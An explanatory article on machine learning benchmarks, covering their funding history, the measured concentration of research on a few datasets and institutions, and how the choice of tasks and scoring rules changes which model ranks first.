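# The Benchmark Lottery and the Concentration of Machine Learning Research on Reused Datasets

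## What benchmarks are and why machine learning relies on them

A machine learning benchmark is a dataset paired with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models or methods. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program, called a model, learns to do a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers can seldom predict from theory which of two learning methods will do better on photographs or recorded speech, so they run both on the same data and compare the scores. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) summarizes the practice as splitting the data in two, letting people do whatever they like with one part, and ranking their models on the other. The best published score at a given time is called the state of the art (SOTA). According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025),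 researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the SOTA.

### From collected photographs to a published score

A dataset is a collection of examples. In ImageNet, a very large dataset, each example is a photograph labelled with the name of what it shows. The makers took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning, so that "car" and "automobile" fall into one group. They gathered candidate pictures for each category from search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr, then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, to decide whether each picture belonged. The textbook chapter *Datasets* reports that about 49,000 people in 167 countries did this work. The first release had about 5,000 categories with about 600 pictures in each, and the autumn 2011 release had about 32,000 categories.

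The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly competition held from 2010 to 2017, used part of that collection as a benchmark. Researchers who speak of "ImageNet" today usually mean the competition's image classification data from 2012. It covers 1,000 categories, of which 118 are dog breeds and three describe people (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). Nobody has fully explained why these categories were chosen, though computer vision researchers at the time wanted a test with many classes, some of them very similar.

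Benchmark data is split into a training set, from which a model learns, and a test set, which is kept out of training and used only to score the model. A metric turns the model's answers on the test set into a number. For image classification, the usual metric is accuracy, the share of pictures the model labels correctly. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score.

MNIST is an older benchmark that consists of small images of handwritten digits. Yann LeCun, one of its makers, kept an informal leaderboard for it on his website. On February 2, 1999, the error rates listed there ranged from 12.0% for a plain linear classifier down to 0.7% for a version of LeNet, a neural network. On the standard test set of 10,000 digits, those rates correspond to 1,200 and 70 misread digits.

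The best-known ImageNet result is the low error rate achieved in 2012 by AlexNet, a neural network with several layers. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), this result is widely acknowledged as the start of the shift to deep learning, which uses many-layered networks with very large numbers of adjustable parameters.

A benchmark suite combines several benchmarks, usually with one overall score. Examples are GLUE, a suite of language tasks from 2018, and its successor SuperGLUE, which has eight tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) points out that the scores are most commonly averaged. A model that does badly on any one task may therefore lose its place in the ranking even if it does well on the rest.

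A test score is of interest mainly as an estimate. For a model f and n test examples, each with an input x and a correct label y, the measured error is

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where ℓ is the penalty for a single answer, for instance 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Researchers want to know the expected error, which is the average penalty over all the examples that the same source could ever supply. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the step from one to the other. The test examples must be independent of the models, they must be independent draws from one fixed source, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of each condition can be enough in particular cases. Even when all three hold, the estimate covers only further examples from that source. A low error on ImageNet's photographs supports a prediction about more photographs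 collected in the same way, and any claim about X-rays, or about "vision" in general, needs further argument.

### How funders introduced shared tests

Benchmarks originated outside machine learning, as measures of hardware performance that helped buyers choose between machines, according to *More than Marketing?* (2024). Some early researchers in pattern recognition also shared data. Bill Highleyman, whose 1959 thesis on handwritten characters outlined many of the later principles, sent his dataset to colleagues by post. On most accounts, pressure from research funders made the practice a norm.

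In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed the large American investment in machine translation and concluded that the field was prone to "glamor and deceit". He thought researchers admired theories of language without checking how well the theories worked for translation. According to *50 Years of Data Science* (Donoho, 2017), which follows an account by the linguist Mark Liberman, Pierce's verdict reduced US machine translation research to almost nothing for decades. By the mid-1980s artificial intelligence as a whole was in a funding slump, later known as an AI winter, because the field had so often promised more than it delivered.

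Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits Charles Wayne with finding a way to get speech and language research funded. Wayne, who managed programmes at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, proposed funding research whose results an outsider could score. He had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produce shared speech datasets, and he graded the programme by how well systems recognised the speech in them. One early dataset, TIMIT, grew out of a 1986 DARPA programme and contains recordings of 630 speakers reading ten sentences each. A prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, already divided into training and test data. Church judges that no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

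Meanwhile, a team at IBM was making progress on machine translation using Canadian government documents that existed in both English and French, and by the late 1980s DARPA had adopted the same method for translation. Liberman calls this method the common task framework (or common task method). Donoho lists its ingredients: a public training dataset, competitors working on the same task, and a referee who runs each submission on hidden test data and reports the score automatically. Historians of the method divide the credit differently. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) presents Fred Jelinek of IBM, alongside Wayne, as a driver of it from the mid-1980s. The method appealed to DARPA because a plot of falling error rates showed the progress its grants had funded.

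Funders were not the only reason benchmarks spread. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download, and researchers took it up quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones. Language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), however, remembered a period when DARPA funding required no deliverables, and dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s. One of them connected the change with Anthony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001, whose attitude this participant summed up as "show me the metrics". These are memories from decades later, but they suggest that benchmarking, which speech researchers were using in the 1980s, took another ten years or more to reach the rest of the field.

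### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks make it easy to compare methods, so researchers do it more often. *Datasets* quotes Church's recollection that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year came to evaluate themselves every hour. Frequent evaluation matters because progress under the common task framework has usually come from many small improvements, as Liberman observed, with error rates falling by a fixed percentage each year towards a floor that depends on the task and the data. A shared test set removes the variation that comes from testing on different data. Two laboratories with their own private test data could not detect a gain of 1%, because the difference between their datasets would obscure it. Even a careful attempt to rebuild ImageNet's test set by the original procedure produced noticeably different scores.

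Shared data also makes it cheaper to enter the field. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) note that a wealthy institution can pay once to collect and label the examples, and then anyone may use them. The Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how subscribers would rate films, drew 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams between 2006 and 2009. One contestant, under the pseudonym Simon Funk, is often credited with discovering how well matrix factorisation worked for recommendations. Other researchers had proposed the technique for films in 1998, but only a clear public leaderboard established that it beat the usual methods. The contest is still unequal even when the data is free, because building the models can take considerable resources.

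A single agreed number lets a community decide quickly what counts as progress. In AIhub's 2022 interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, Bernard Koch estimated that for some tasks, perhaps five graduate students could read a paper and its code and judge the contribution in detail. Far more people can read a score. Koch attributed part of machine learning's rapid growth over the preceding decade to this easier evaluation, because researchers could post papers at once and rely on benchmark results for credibility, with less dependence on peer review or on a theoretical consensus that forms slowly.

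A good benchmark score can also change researchers' minds about a method. Before AlexNet, most machine learning researchers considered deep neural networks impractical to compute and theoretically inelegant. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), argues that it took striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood to start changing this view, and that without such benchmarks the change might have come many years later or never. But benchmark results had also helped to turn researchers away from neural networks in the 1990s. A rival method, the support vector machine, was competitive with neural networks on that decade's digit benchmarks, and *Datasets* gives this as one reason why interest in neural networks dwindled.

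Donoho makes the strongest claim for the method, that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the common task framework systematically. Protein structure prediction is a later example that fits. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that had far outperformed earlier methods on CASP, a benchmark challenge that dates from 1994. The pattern is real, but it does not isolate the effect of the benchmarks, because a task with a clear right answer and plentiful examples is both easy to score and the kind that a machine can most readily learn. Donoho adds that a winning entry is essentially ready for use, though he concedes in a footnote that Netflix never implemented the algorithm that won its contest.

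### The life of a benchmark

Dehghani and colleagues divide the career of a benchmark into five stages.

A benchmark may begin as just an example in a paper about a new method, as the Stanford Sentiment Treebank did. Researchers present others, such as SQuAD, a set of questions about passages of text, as shared tasks from the start. A new benchmark then either gains users or falls out of use. Early submissions and citations attract more of both, and a leaderboard helps, while an awkward metric or many similar benchmarks can keep people from adopting it. An influential paper can also make an obscure benchmark popular, as happened with a task on subject-verb agreement after researchers used it to show an advantage of older recurrent networks over Transformers, the network design behind most current language models.

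In the active stage, many groups submit results, and any new state of the art draws attention. The benchmark reaches maturity when the community considers the task solved or can make no more meaningful progress on it. SQuAD matured after models matched human scores, and the remaining researchers competed for the last hundredth of a percentage point. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. In the last stage, renewal, the original makers or others publish a harder or corrected version. SQuAD got a second edition, and MNIST got a larger and more accurate replacement called QMNIST.

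The scheme is based on examples, not on a count of how many benchmarks reach each stage, and real cases can differ from it. Methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, yet researchers were still actively using it two decades after its release.

### Comparing two rankings

Much of the argument about benchmarks concerns whether two of them put the same models in the same order. Rank correlation expresses this as a number from -1 to 1. Suppose that four models have these invented scores:

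| Model | Score on benchmark X | Rank on X | Score on benchmark Y | Rank on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 74 | 2 |
| B | 88 | 2 | 79 | 1 |
| C | 81 | 3 | 70 | 3 |
| D | 75 | 4 | 66 | 4 |

Kendall's version compares the models in pairs. Four models form six pairs, and X and Y order five of them the same way, differing only on A and B. The score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's version uses the number of places each model moves between the two rankings. A and B each move one place and the others don't move, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the formula 1 − 6 × 2/(4 × (4² − 1)) gives 0.8. Both measures equal 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly reversed orders.

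Two features of the example also apply to real comparisons. First, every model scores 9 to 16 points lower on Y than on X, but this does not affect the correlation, which depends only on the models' order. Second, the correlation is fairly high even though a different model ranks first on each benchmark. A researcher can therefore use the correlation to tell whether a field's methods keep roughly the same order, but has to check separately whether the same method comes first.

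### Three separate questions

Discussions of benchmarking often run together three questions that need different evidence.

Koch and colleagues counted dataset use and found that within most tasks, research had become more concentrated on a few datasets between 2015 and 2020. The count alone is not evidence that anyone has drawn a false conclusion, and Koch said in the AIhub interview that the study had not tested for such harm.

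Dehghani and colleagues say that the choice of dataset often changes which method wins. They use the term "benchmark lottery" for the claim that factors other than a method's merit, above all the choice of benchmark, decide which method looks superior. Whether this happens in a given field cannot be inferred from how concentrated its research is on a few datasets. A field could depend on a single dataset and lose little if the methods that win there also win elsewhere. It could also spread its work evenly over fifty datasets and find a different winner on each, which would give a practitioner no help in choosing a method.

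Repeated use of a test set can make its examples less independent of the models being tested. A researcher who tries many variants of a model and keeps the one with the best test score may be selecting partly for quirks of those particular examples. If so, scores rise without an equal gain on fresh data, an effect known as adaptive overfitting. Testing on new examples from the same source would reveal this effect but would not fix a badly chosen task, because the task would be the same. In the interview, Koch used "overfitting" for a different problem, in which the data covers too narrow a slice of the real world. A dataset can have this problem from its first use.

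## How concentrated research is on a few datasets

The main evidence that machine learning research has become more concentrated on a few datasets is a count by Koch and colleagues, who describe it as the first quantitative analysis of benchmarking practice across the whole field. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for later years. Newer studies are narrower and mostly concern large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots.

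### The Papers With Code data

Koch and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a website that linked machine learning papers to datasets and tables of results. Researchers at Facebook AI Research created the site, but volunteers supplied much of its content. Anyone could add a task or a result from a publicly available paper, and software then searched for further papers by keyword. On June 16, 2021, the team found 4,384 datasets on the site and collected 60,647 papers linked to them.

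These records were noisy, since the software could link a paper to a dataset just because the paper named it several times. The team discarded every use in which the paper and the dataset had no task label in common (a task is a problem such as sentiment analysis or face recognition). They also left out datasets that only their makers had used. Some of the most popular datasets, including MNIST and ImageNet, had no task label, so two of the authors labelled the 90 most used unlabelled datasets by hand. The team dropped the other 550, which made up about 10% of all uses.

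Finally, the team left out subtasks, such as filling in missing parts of an image, because including them alongside broad tasks, such as image generation, would have counted some uses twice. Of the broad tasks, they kept those with more than 34 papers, the median. That left 133 tasks, with 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets in 26,691 papers.

### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes. Here it is 0 if a task's papers use all of its datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For n datasets with x₁, x₂, … xₙ uses, the formula is

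G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ))

Suppose a task has five datasets, with 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4 uses. The differences within the ten possible pairs add up to 252. The formula counts each pair twice, which gives 504. The divisor is 2 × 5 × 100, or 1,000, so G is about 0.50.

With few datasets, this formula cannot reach 1. If all 100 uses went to one of the five datasets, G would be only 0.8. Multiplying by n/(n − 1), here 5/4, raises G to 1 in that extreme case and to 0.63 in the earlier example. Koch and colleagues used this corrected version and excluded any task, or any single year of a task, with fewer than 10 papers.

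### The rise from 2015 to 2020

By 2020 the median task had a Gini coefficient of 0.60, close to the value in the example. For scale, Koch and colleagues cite World Bank figures for income, which run from about 0.25 in Slovenia to 0.63 in South Africa, with the United States at 0.41. The comparison is loose, since a country has millions of incomes while a task may have only a few dozen datasets.

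The coefficient might rise only because tasks grew or aged, so the team fitted a regression to each task's coefficient in each year, controlling for the task's age and number of papers. The regression gave every task its own baseline and let the trend differ between computer vision, language processing and methodology (general techniques such as transfer learning). For a task of average size and age, it predicts a rise of 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the five-dataset example, that is roughly the change from 51, 22, 13, 8 and 6 uses (a coefficient of 0.52) to the original 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4, with the leading dataset's share growing from about half to three fifths.

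### Borrowed datasets

Researchers often test on a dataset that somebody built for a different task. ImageNet, for instance, began as a benchmark for recognising and locating objects, and researchers later used it to evaluate programs that generate images. Koch and colleagues calculated two shares for each task. One is the proportion of papers that use borrowed datasets, and the other is the proportion of the task's datasets that researchers created for that task. These are the medians:

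| | All tasks | Computer vision | Methodology | Language processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using borrowed datasets | 57.8% | 71.9% | 74.1% | 27.4% |
| Datasets created for the task | 62.5% | 53.3% | 52.6% | 76.0% |

Across all tasks, most datasets were created for the task that uses them, but most papers use datasets borrowed from other tasks. This can happen if the borrowed datasets are much more popular. For example, a task might have five datasets of its own, each used in 8 papers, and three borrowed ones, each used in 20. Five of the eight datasets (62.5%) are the task's own, but 60 of the 100 papers use a borrowed one. The gap between creation and use is probably wider than the figures show, since they leave out datasets that nobody but their creators used. By a conservative count of the whole site, 3,760 datasets had fewer than five papers each. Eight had more than 500 uses: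 Penn Treebank, CelebA, SQuAD, KITTI, MNIST, Cityscapes, ImageNet and COCO.

Image generation is an extreme case of borrowing datasets from other tasks. Only 7.49% of its papers evaluated on a dataset developed for image generation, and among the most used datasets only FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, was made for that purpose. Borrowing is not necessarily a fault, and Koch and colleagues note that sharing datasets between tasks has been central to progress in methods. Their data also includes both researchers who add new labels to an old dataset to suit the new task and those who use it unchanged. Using a dataset unchanged leaves more room for a mismatch between the data and the problem, but the count does not show how often researchers do this.

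Communities make many datasets but use few of them, partly because researchers gain credibility by competing on a benchmark their peers already know. Koch and colleagues also give two reasons to expect concentration even in a well-run field. First, a community has to work intensively on a benchmark to find out whether it is valid and useful, and to agree on it as a measure of progress. Second, some data is expensive or hard to obtain, such as anonymised medical records or logs from self-driving cars, so only a few institutions can supply it. These are good reasons for some concentration, but they don't establish how much is healthy, and Koch and colleagues were still concerned by how much they found.

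### Twelve institutions

Koch and colleagues credited each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it. Twelve institutions, which they describe as elite and primarily Western, accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses in this part of the study. The Gini coefficient across institutions had risen above 0.80 in the latest years. Relaxing the rule about matching task labels raised the number of uses to 78,289, and nine institutions then accounted for half: Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, AT&T, Max Planck, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Google, New York University and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago.

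All the credit for a dataset goes to one author's institution, so a single very popular dataset can put an institution on this list. The result is good evidence of where the dominant datasets come from, but weaker evidence of who produces many of them. The authors suspect that a few institutions can shape the field's research agenda through these datasets, but they did not test this.

When a field relies on only a few datasets, a defect in one of them affects a large share of its results. In face recognition, for example, companies, the US military or the Chinese government had exclusively funded four of the eight leading datasets, and those four accounted for about a third of all uses. Two of the eight, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, had recently been withdrawn, MS-Celeb-1M over serious ethical violations. Earlier audits had found large racial and gender biases in several of these datasets, and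 police forces were already using the technology.

### How far the count can be trusted

The first doubt is whether Papers With Code covers enough papers. Koch and colleagues checked it against all 46,774 papers that ten leading conferences published from 2015 to 2020. The site had 58.9% of them, but those papers had received 89.3% of the citations, so most of the missing papers had few citations. Coverage rose from 38.9% of the 2015 papers to 68.8% of the 2020 papers. This check does not test whether the site recorded every dataset used in the papers it had. If volunteers and software were more likely to record famous datasets, the count would exaggerate concentration.

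The level of concentration also depends on how one groups the data. With all years pooled, the median coefficient for the 133 tasks is 0.72. It falls to 0.65 if all 269 broad tasks are included and to 0.48 if the subtasks are added, although the authors warn that the coefficient is unreliable for such small groups. The upward trend, however, persists in these larger samples, except among the smallest broad tasks. It also appears with Pielou evenness, another measure of how equally the datasets are used.

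Language processing, the area that produced today's language models, is the main exception, with only thin evidence that concentration rose there before 2021. In the regression, the coefficients for the general trend and for language processing almost cancel out, leaving close to no yearly increase. However, the direction of this estimate changes between versions of the model, and when all 269 tasks are included, the difference between language processing and other areas is no longer statistically significant. The authors suggest that text may be easier to collect and label than other data, or that larger communities may be more inclined to build their own datasets. They found only weak correlations with community size, none of them statistically significant.

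The Gini coefficient is also hard to interpret, because it can rise when the leading datasets take a larger share of uses or when there are more datasets that hardly anyone uses. Suppose researchers add five new datasets to the example with 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4 uses, and each new one is used once. The leading dataset's share drops from 60% to 57%, yet the corrected Gini coefficient rises from 0.63 to 0.77. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the shares, falls from 0.42 to 0.38. Koch and colleagues' figures do not fully separate the two possible causes of a rising Gini coefficient.

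The coefficient also does not depend on how good the datasets are. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to look for faults such as wrong answers and unclear instructions in 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged major faults in 137 of 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but in only 5 of 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Developers of leading models report scores on both. The fault rates are approximate. In three validation tests, only 41% to 58% of the agent's findings closely matched faults that people had already documented, though people had not always documented every fault.

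### Benchmarks that few people use

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used a later copy of the Papers With Code data to follow 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Only 51% of them had results from three or more points in time. Researchers created new language benchmarks at an accelerating rate from 2015 to 2018, but from 2019 many benchmarks received no new state-of-the-art results, or no results at all.

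The top 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the remaining 90%, and the top 5% of computer vision datasets appeared in as many as the remaining 95%. Age explains part of this inequality, because older datasets have had more time to gain users. When Ott and colleagues looked only at datasets whose first results dated from 2018, use was less concentrated, but the top 22% in language processing and the top 21% in vision still appeared in as many papers as all the others. The gap between the two fields also almost disappeared.

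The team then compared the 20 most used datasets from 2018 with 20 of the least used. The popular ones served more kinds of task, and 35% had their own leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with 20% of the others. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no clear difference. The sample of 40 datasets is too small to establish what makes a dataset popular, but the differences are worth following up.

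To study saturation, Ott and colleagues took 1,079 series of record scores, each with at least five entries over at least a year, and sorted them by shape. Scores grew steadily in 460 series, rose early and then improved little in 378, and stayed flat for a time before jumping in 241. A curve can flatten because models have reached the maximum score, methods have stalled or researchers have lost interest, so the 378 series cannot all be counted as saturated benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a more recent study of 60 text benchmarks for language models, found that saturation generally increases with age, but that benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age.

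Ott and colleagues, however, estimated from a sample of 365 papers that the website held only about a third of all state-of-the-art results. The estimate is rough, because just 14 papers in the sample reported such a result. Their study also doesn't independently confirm the 2021 findings, since any gaps in the website's records would affect both.

### What has been measured since

Papers With Code shut down in July 2025, though its data remains public, according to the online course provider Coursera. CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), a page promoting a rival site, adds that Meta closed Papers With Code and that its address now leads to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. A member of Hugging Face's open-source team, nielz_r, has begun to rebuild the leaderboards using AI agents to read the papers. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, he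 wrote that he had so far covered only high-impact papers. A count based on this selection would probably overstate concentration.

Koch and colleagues' 2021 study therefore still has the latest figures for the field as a whole, and they stop at 2020. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) still cite it on the concentration of benchmark use in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. The collection of results behind *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is a possible new source. On June 4, 2026, it held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. However, it over-represents English-language benchmarks and the largest models, and it records models' scores rather than which datasets researchers choose for their papers.

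The number of new benchmarks has grown rapidly. In *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) used a language model to identify papers that introduced or substantially updated a resource for evaluating language models. The number of such papers rose from 160 in 2022 to 2,735 in 2024 and 5,277 in 2025, with 5,734 in the first eight months of 2026. Wang chose not to measure how many of these resources others went on to use.

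The reports that developers publish with new models give some idea of which benchmarks get used. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, collected the scores in the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. They started with 416 benchmarks. After merging different versions and removing benchmarks with scores for fewer than three models, they had 158. Counts for some of the best-known ones show how unequal the use is:

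| Benchmark | What it tests | Models with a reported score | Share of the 117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 61 | 52% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 56 | 48% |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice academic questions | 47 | 40% |
| BrowseComp | Finding information on the web | 36 | 31% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 27 | 23% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 10 | 9% |
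| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 4 | 3% |

The most reported benchmark in this table appears for only about half of the models, so developers share a core of tests but do not all use the same set. The core also changes quickly. GSM8K and HumanEval were standard tests of language models a few years earlier. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had no reported score on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, or on the mathematics test MATH-500. In several recent reports, developers favour harder tests such as GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI. Saturation is one likely reason, but a developer may also leave out a score because of cost or because it is unflattering. Release reports therefore show only what companies choose to publish, and they do not cover the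 rest of machine learning research.

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, come closest to a new measure of concentration. They scored language model benchmarks by citations and GitHub stars (users' bookmarks on the code-sharing site), then divided the credit for each benchmark among its authors' institutions. They report that the top three of 424 institutions hold about 49% of this "authority", with a Gini coefficient of 0.89. However, citations and stars measure attention, and a researcher can cite a benchmark without running it.

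The headline numbers also conflict with others in the same paper. A robustness table starts from a Gini coefficient of 0.675, which falls to between 0.58 and 0.65 after adjustments for age. The paper also reports that the leading institution has a 31% share, which alone would contribute 0.096 to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, yet it gives a total of only 0.042. The finding that attention is unequal seems safe, but 0.89 should not be read as an increase from the 0.60 from 2020. Cebrian and colleagues found no statistically significant change in concentration over time.

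## How the choice of tasks and scoring rule changes the winner

Suppose that a benchmark suite has four tasks and that three methods get these invented scores:

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 77.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 75 | 72 | 76.75 | 1.75 |
| C | 70 | 75 | 82 | 70 | 74.25 | 2.25 |

A has the highest mean. B has the best average rank (average finishing place, where lower is better) because it comes first or second on every task, while A comes last on two. If the suite contained only tasks 2 and 3, C would have the highest mean, with 78.5 against 77.5 for B and 65 for A. Each method wins one of these comparisons, so its inventor could truthfully report that it beat the other two.

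### Task selection bias and random noise

Dehghani and colleagues use the term "benchmark lottery" to cover the choice of benchmark, how a suite combines its scores, and when a method arrives, since a late entrant competes against years of accumulated tricks. Task selection bias is narrower and means that a ranking depends on which tasks researchers chose for the comparison. Dropping tasks 1 and 4 from the example is a case of it, whereas switching from the mean to the average rank changes only the scoring rule. Neither effect requires bad faith, although researchers can also pick favourable tests on purpose.

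Random noise is a separate problem. Training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, so the same method can score differently on each run. A test set is also a limited sample. If each task in the example had 500 test questions, A's lead of 0.25 points on the mean would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 1.3 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. B's 20-point lead over A on task 2 would be far larger than its standard error of about 2.8 points.

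More training runs and more questions would eventually show whether A's mean is really higher than B's, but A would still be far ahead on task 1 and B on task 2.

### Four case studies

Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE's eight tasks from an earlier study. Many of the models were Transformers with some feature altered, such as the way of setting the initial parameters. The team averaged the scores over every possible combination of tasks and ranked the models each time. The 70 possible combinations of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed from each other in their top three. However, the number of winners doesn't show how often each one won, so a single model could have won most of the 70.

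The team also compared ten model designs on eleven selections of tasks, which it picked as examples. The Switch Transformer and a mixture-of-experts model won four selections each, Adaptive Softmax won two and the Universal Transformer won one. Three of the ten designs never reached the top five. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that a suite can filter out weak designs fairly well, even if it cannot settle which of the good ones is best.

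The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) measures how well image models adapt to new tasks from a few examples. Its 19 tasks range from naming flowers to detecting cancer in microscope images and judging distances in simulated scenes. Across 32 models evaluated on every task, the ranking on a single task had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.60 with the ranking on the full suite. If there are no ties, this means the two rankings put about 80% of the pairs of models in the same order. Some tasks had a negative correlation with the full suite. Twelve different models came first on at least one task, and 20 came first on at least one of the 171 possible pairs of tasks. The models differed in design, size and training data, so these results do not isolate the merit of any one method.

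Long Range Arena reports results for eleven Transformer models on five tasks with long inputs: classifying text, matching documents, working through nested lists of operations (ListOps), classifying images pixel by pixel and tracing paths in a picture. A model called BigBird has the best average score but doesn't come first on any task. The ordinary Transformer would have the best average if the path task were left out, and the Sparse Transformer would if ListOps were left out. Dehghani and colleagues list the winners for 26 of the 31 possible combinations of tasks. BigBird wins nine of these, and seven of the eleven models win at least one.

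The Benchmark Lottery compares seven methods on 46 Atari video games and nine simulated control tasks from RL Unplugged, a suite for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from records of past behaviour rather than by trial and error. Researchers usually express an Atari score relative to a human player's. Many used to report the mean over all games, but a few games dominate it, such as Atlantis, where programs score orders of magnitude higher than people. The median is becoming standard instead, and it ranks the seven methods differently from the mean.

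Rankings of the methods on single Atari games had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.49 with the ranking by median score. For the control tasks, which are usually summarized by the mean, the average correlation with the ranking by mean score was about 0.54. Seven methods form 21 pairs, so on a typical game or control task, about five pairs were in the opposite order from the overall ranking.

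### Combining unlike scores

A mean gives a point the same value on every task. In the opening example, A ranks first because of its 18-point lead over B on task 1, which almost makes up for trailing by 20 points on task 2. If scores on task 1 spanned a narrower range, B would win. Tasks where models still have much room to improve also tend to affect the mean more than tasks where all models score close to the maximum.

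Overlapping tasks add to the problem. Two of the VTAB tasks use the same pictures of simple shapes, one for counting objects and one for judging distance, so this kind of picture counts twice in the mean. The distance task also correlates negatively with the overall score.

Dehghani and colleagues list several alternatives to the plain mean. One is to average within each subject area first and then across areas, which stops an area with many tasks from dominating. Another is the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, so one very low score pulls the result down more than it would pull down the plain mean. In the example, the geometric mean puts B first, with 76.7 against 75.8 for A. A third is average rank, which removes differences of scale but treats a two-point lead the same as a 20-point lead. A variant of average rank gives the same rank to all methods whose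 accuracy falls in the same one-point band.

Each scoring rule implies a view of what a good method is, and mathematics alone cannot determine which view is right. A company that needs one model for many jobs may want a rule that penalizes even one bad failure, while a hospital with one kind of image has no reason to care about the other 18 tasks.

### Tasks as voters

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a suite to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some suites average the scores, while others, such as HELM, a large suite of language model tests, use only the rankings. HELM orders models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins across the tasks. This gives the same order as average rank.

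A weakness of rules based on rankings is that adding a method can change which of the existing methods wins, even though their scores stay the same. If we add a fourth method, D, with scores of 90, 50, 60 and 76 to the example, it has the lowest mean and the worst average rank. But it lands between A and B on tasks 1 and 4, which pushes B from second place to third on both. B's average rank worsens from 1.75 to 2.25 while A's stays at 2, so A now wins.

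The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this kind of trouble is hard to avoid. Suppose that there are at least three models and that a rule must turn any possible set of task rankings into one overall ranking, without circles such as A above B, B above C and C above A. A designer might also want the rule to meet three conditions:

- If every task puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
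- No single task always dictates the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order those two, whatever other models take part.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule can meet all of these conditions. Average rank violates the last one, as the example with D shows. Majority voting, which ranks A above B if A wins on more tasks, satisfies it but can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

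In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) give a real example that treats three metrics, instead of tasks, as the voters. On MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. Each model beats one rival and loses to the other, by two metrics to one, so a majority vote has no winner. The team searched sets of three metrics and found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding another model reversed the average-rank order of two others.

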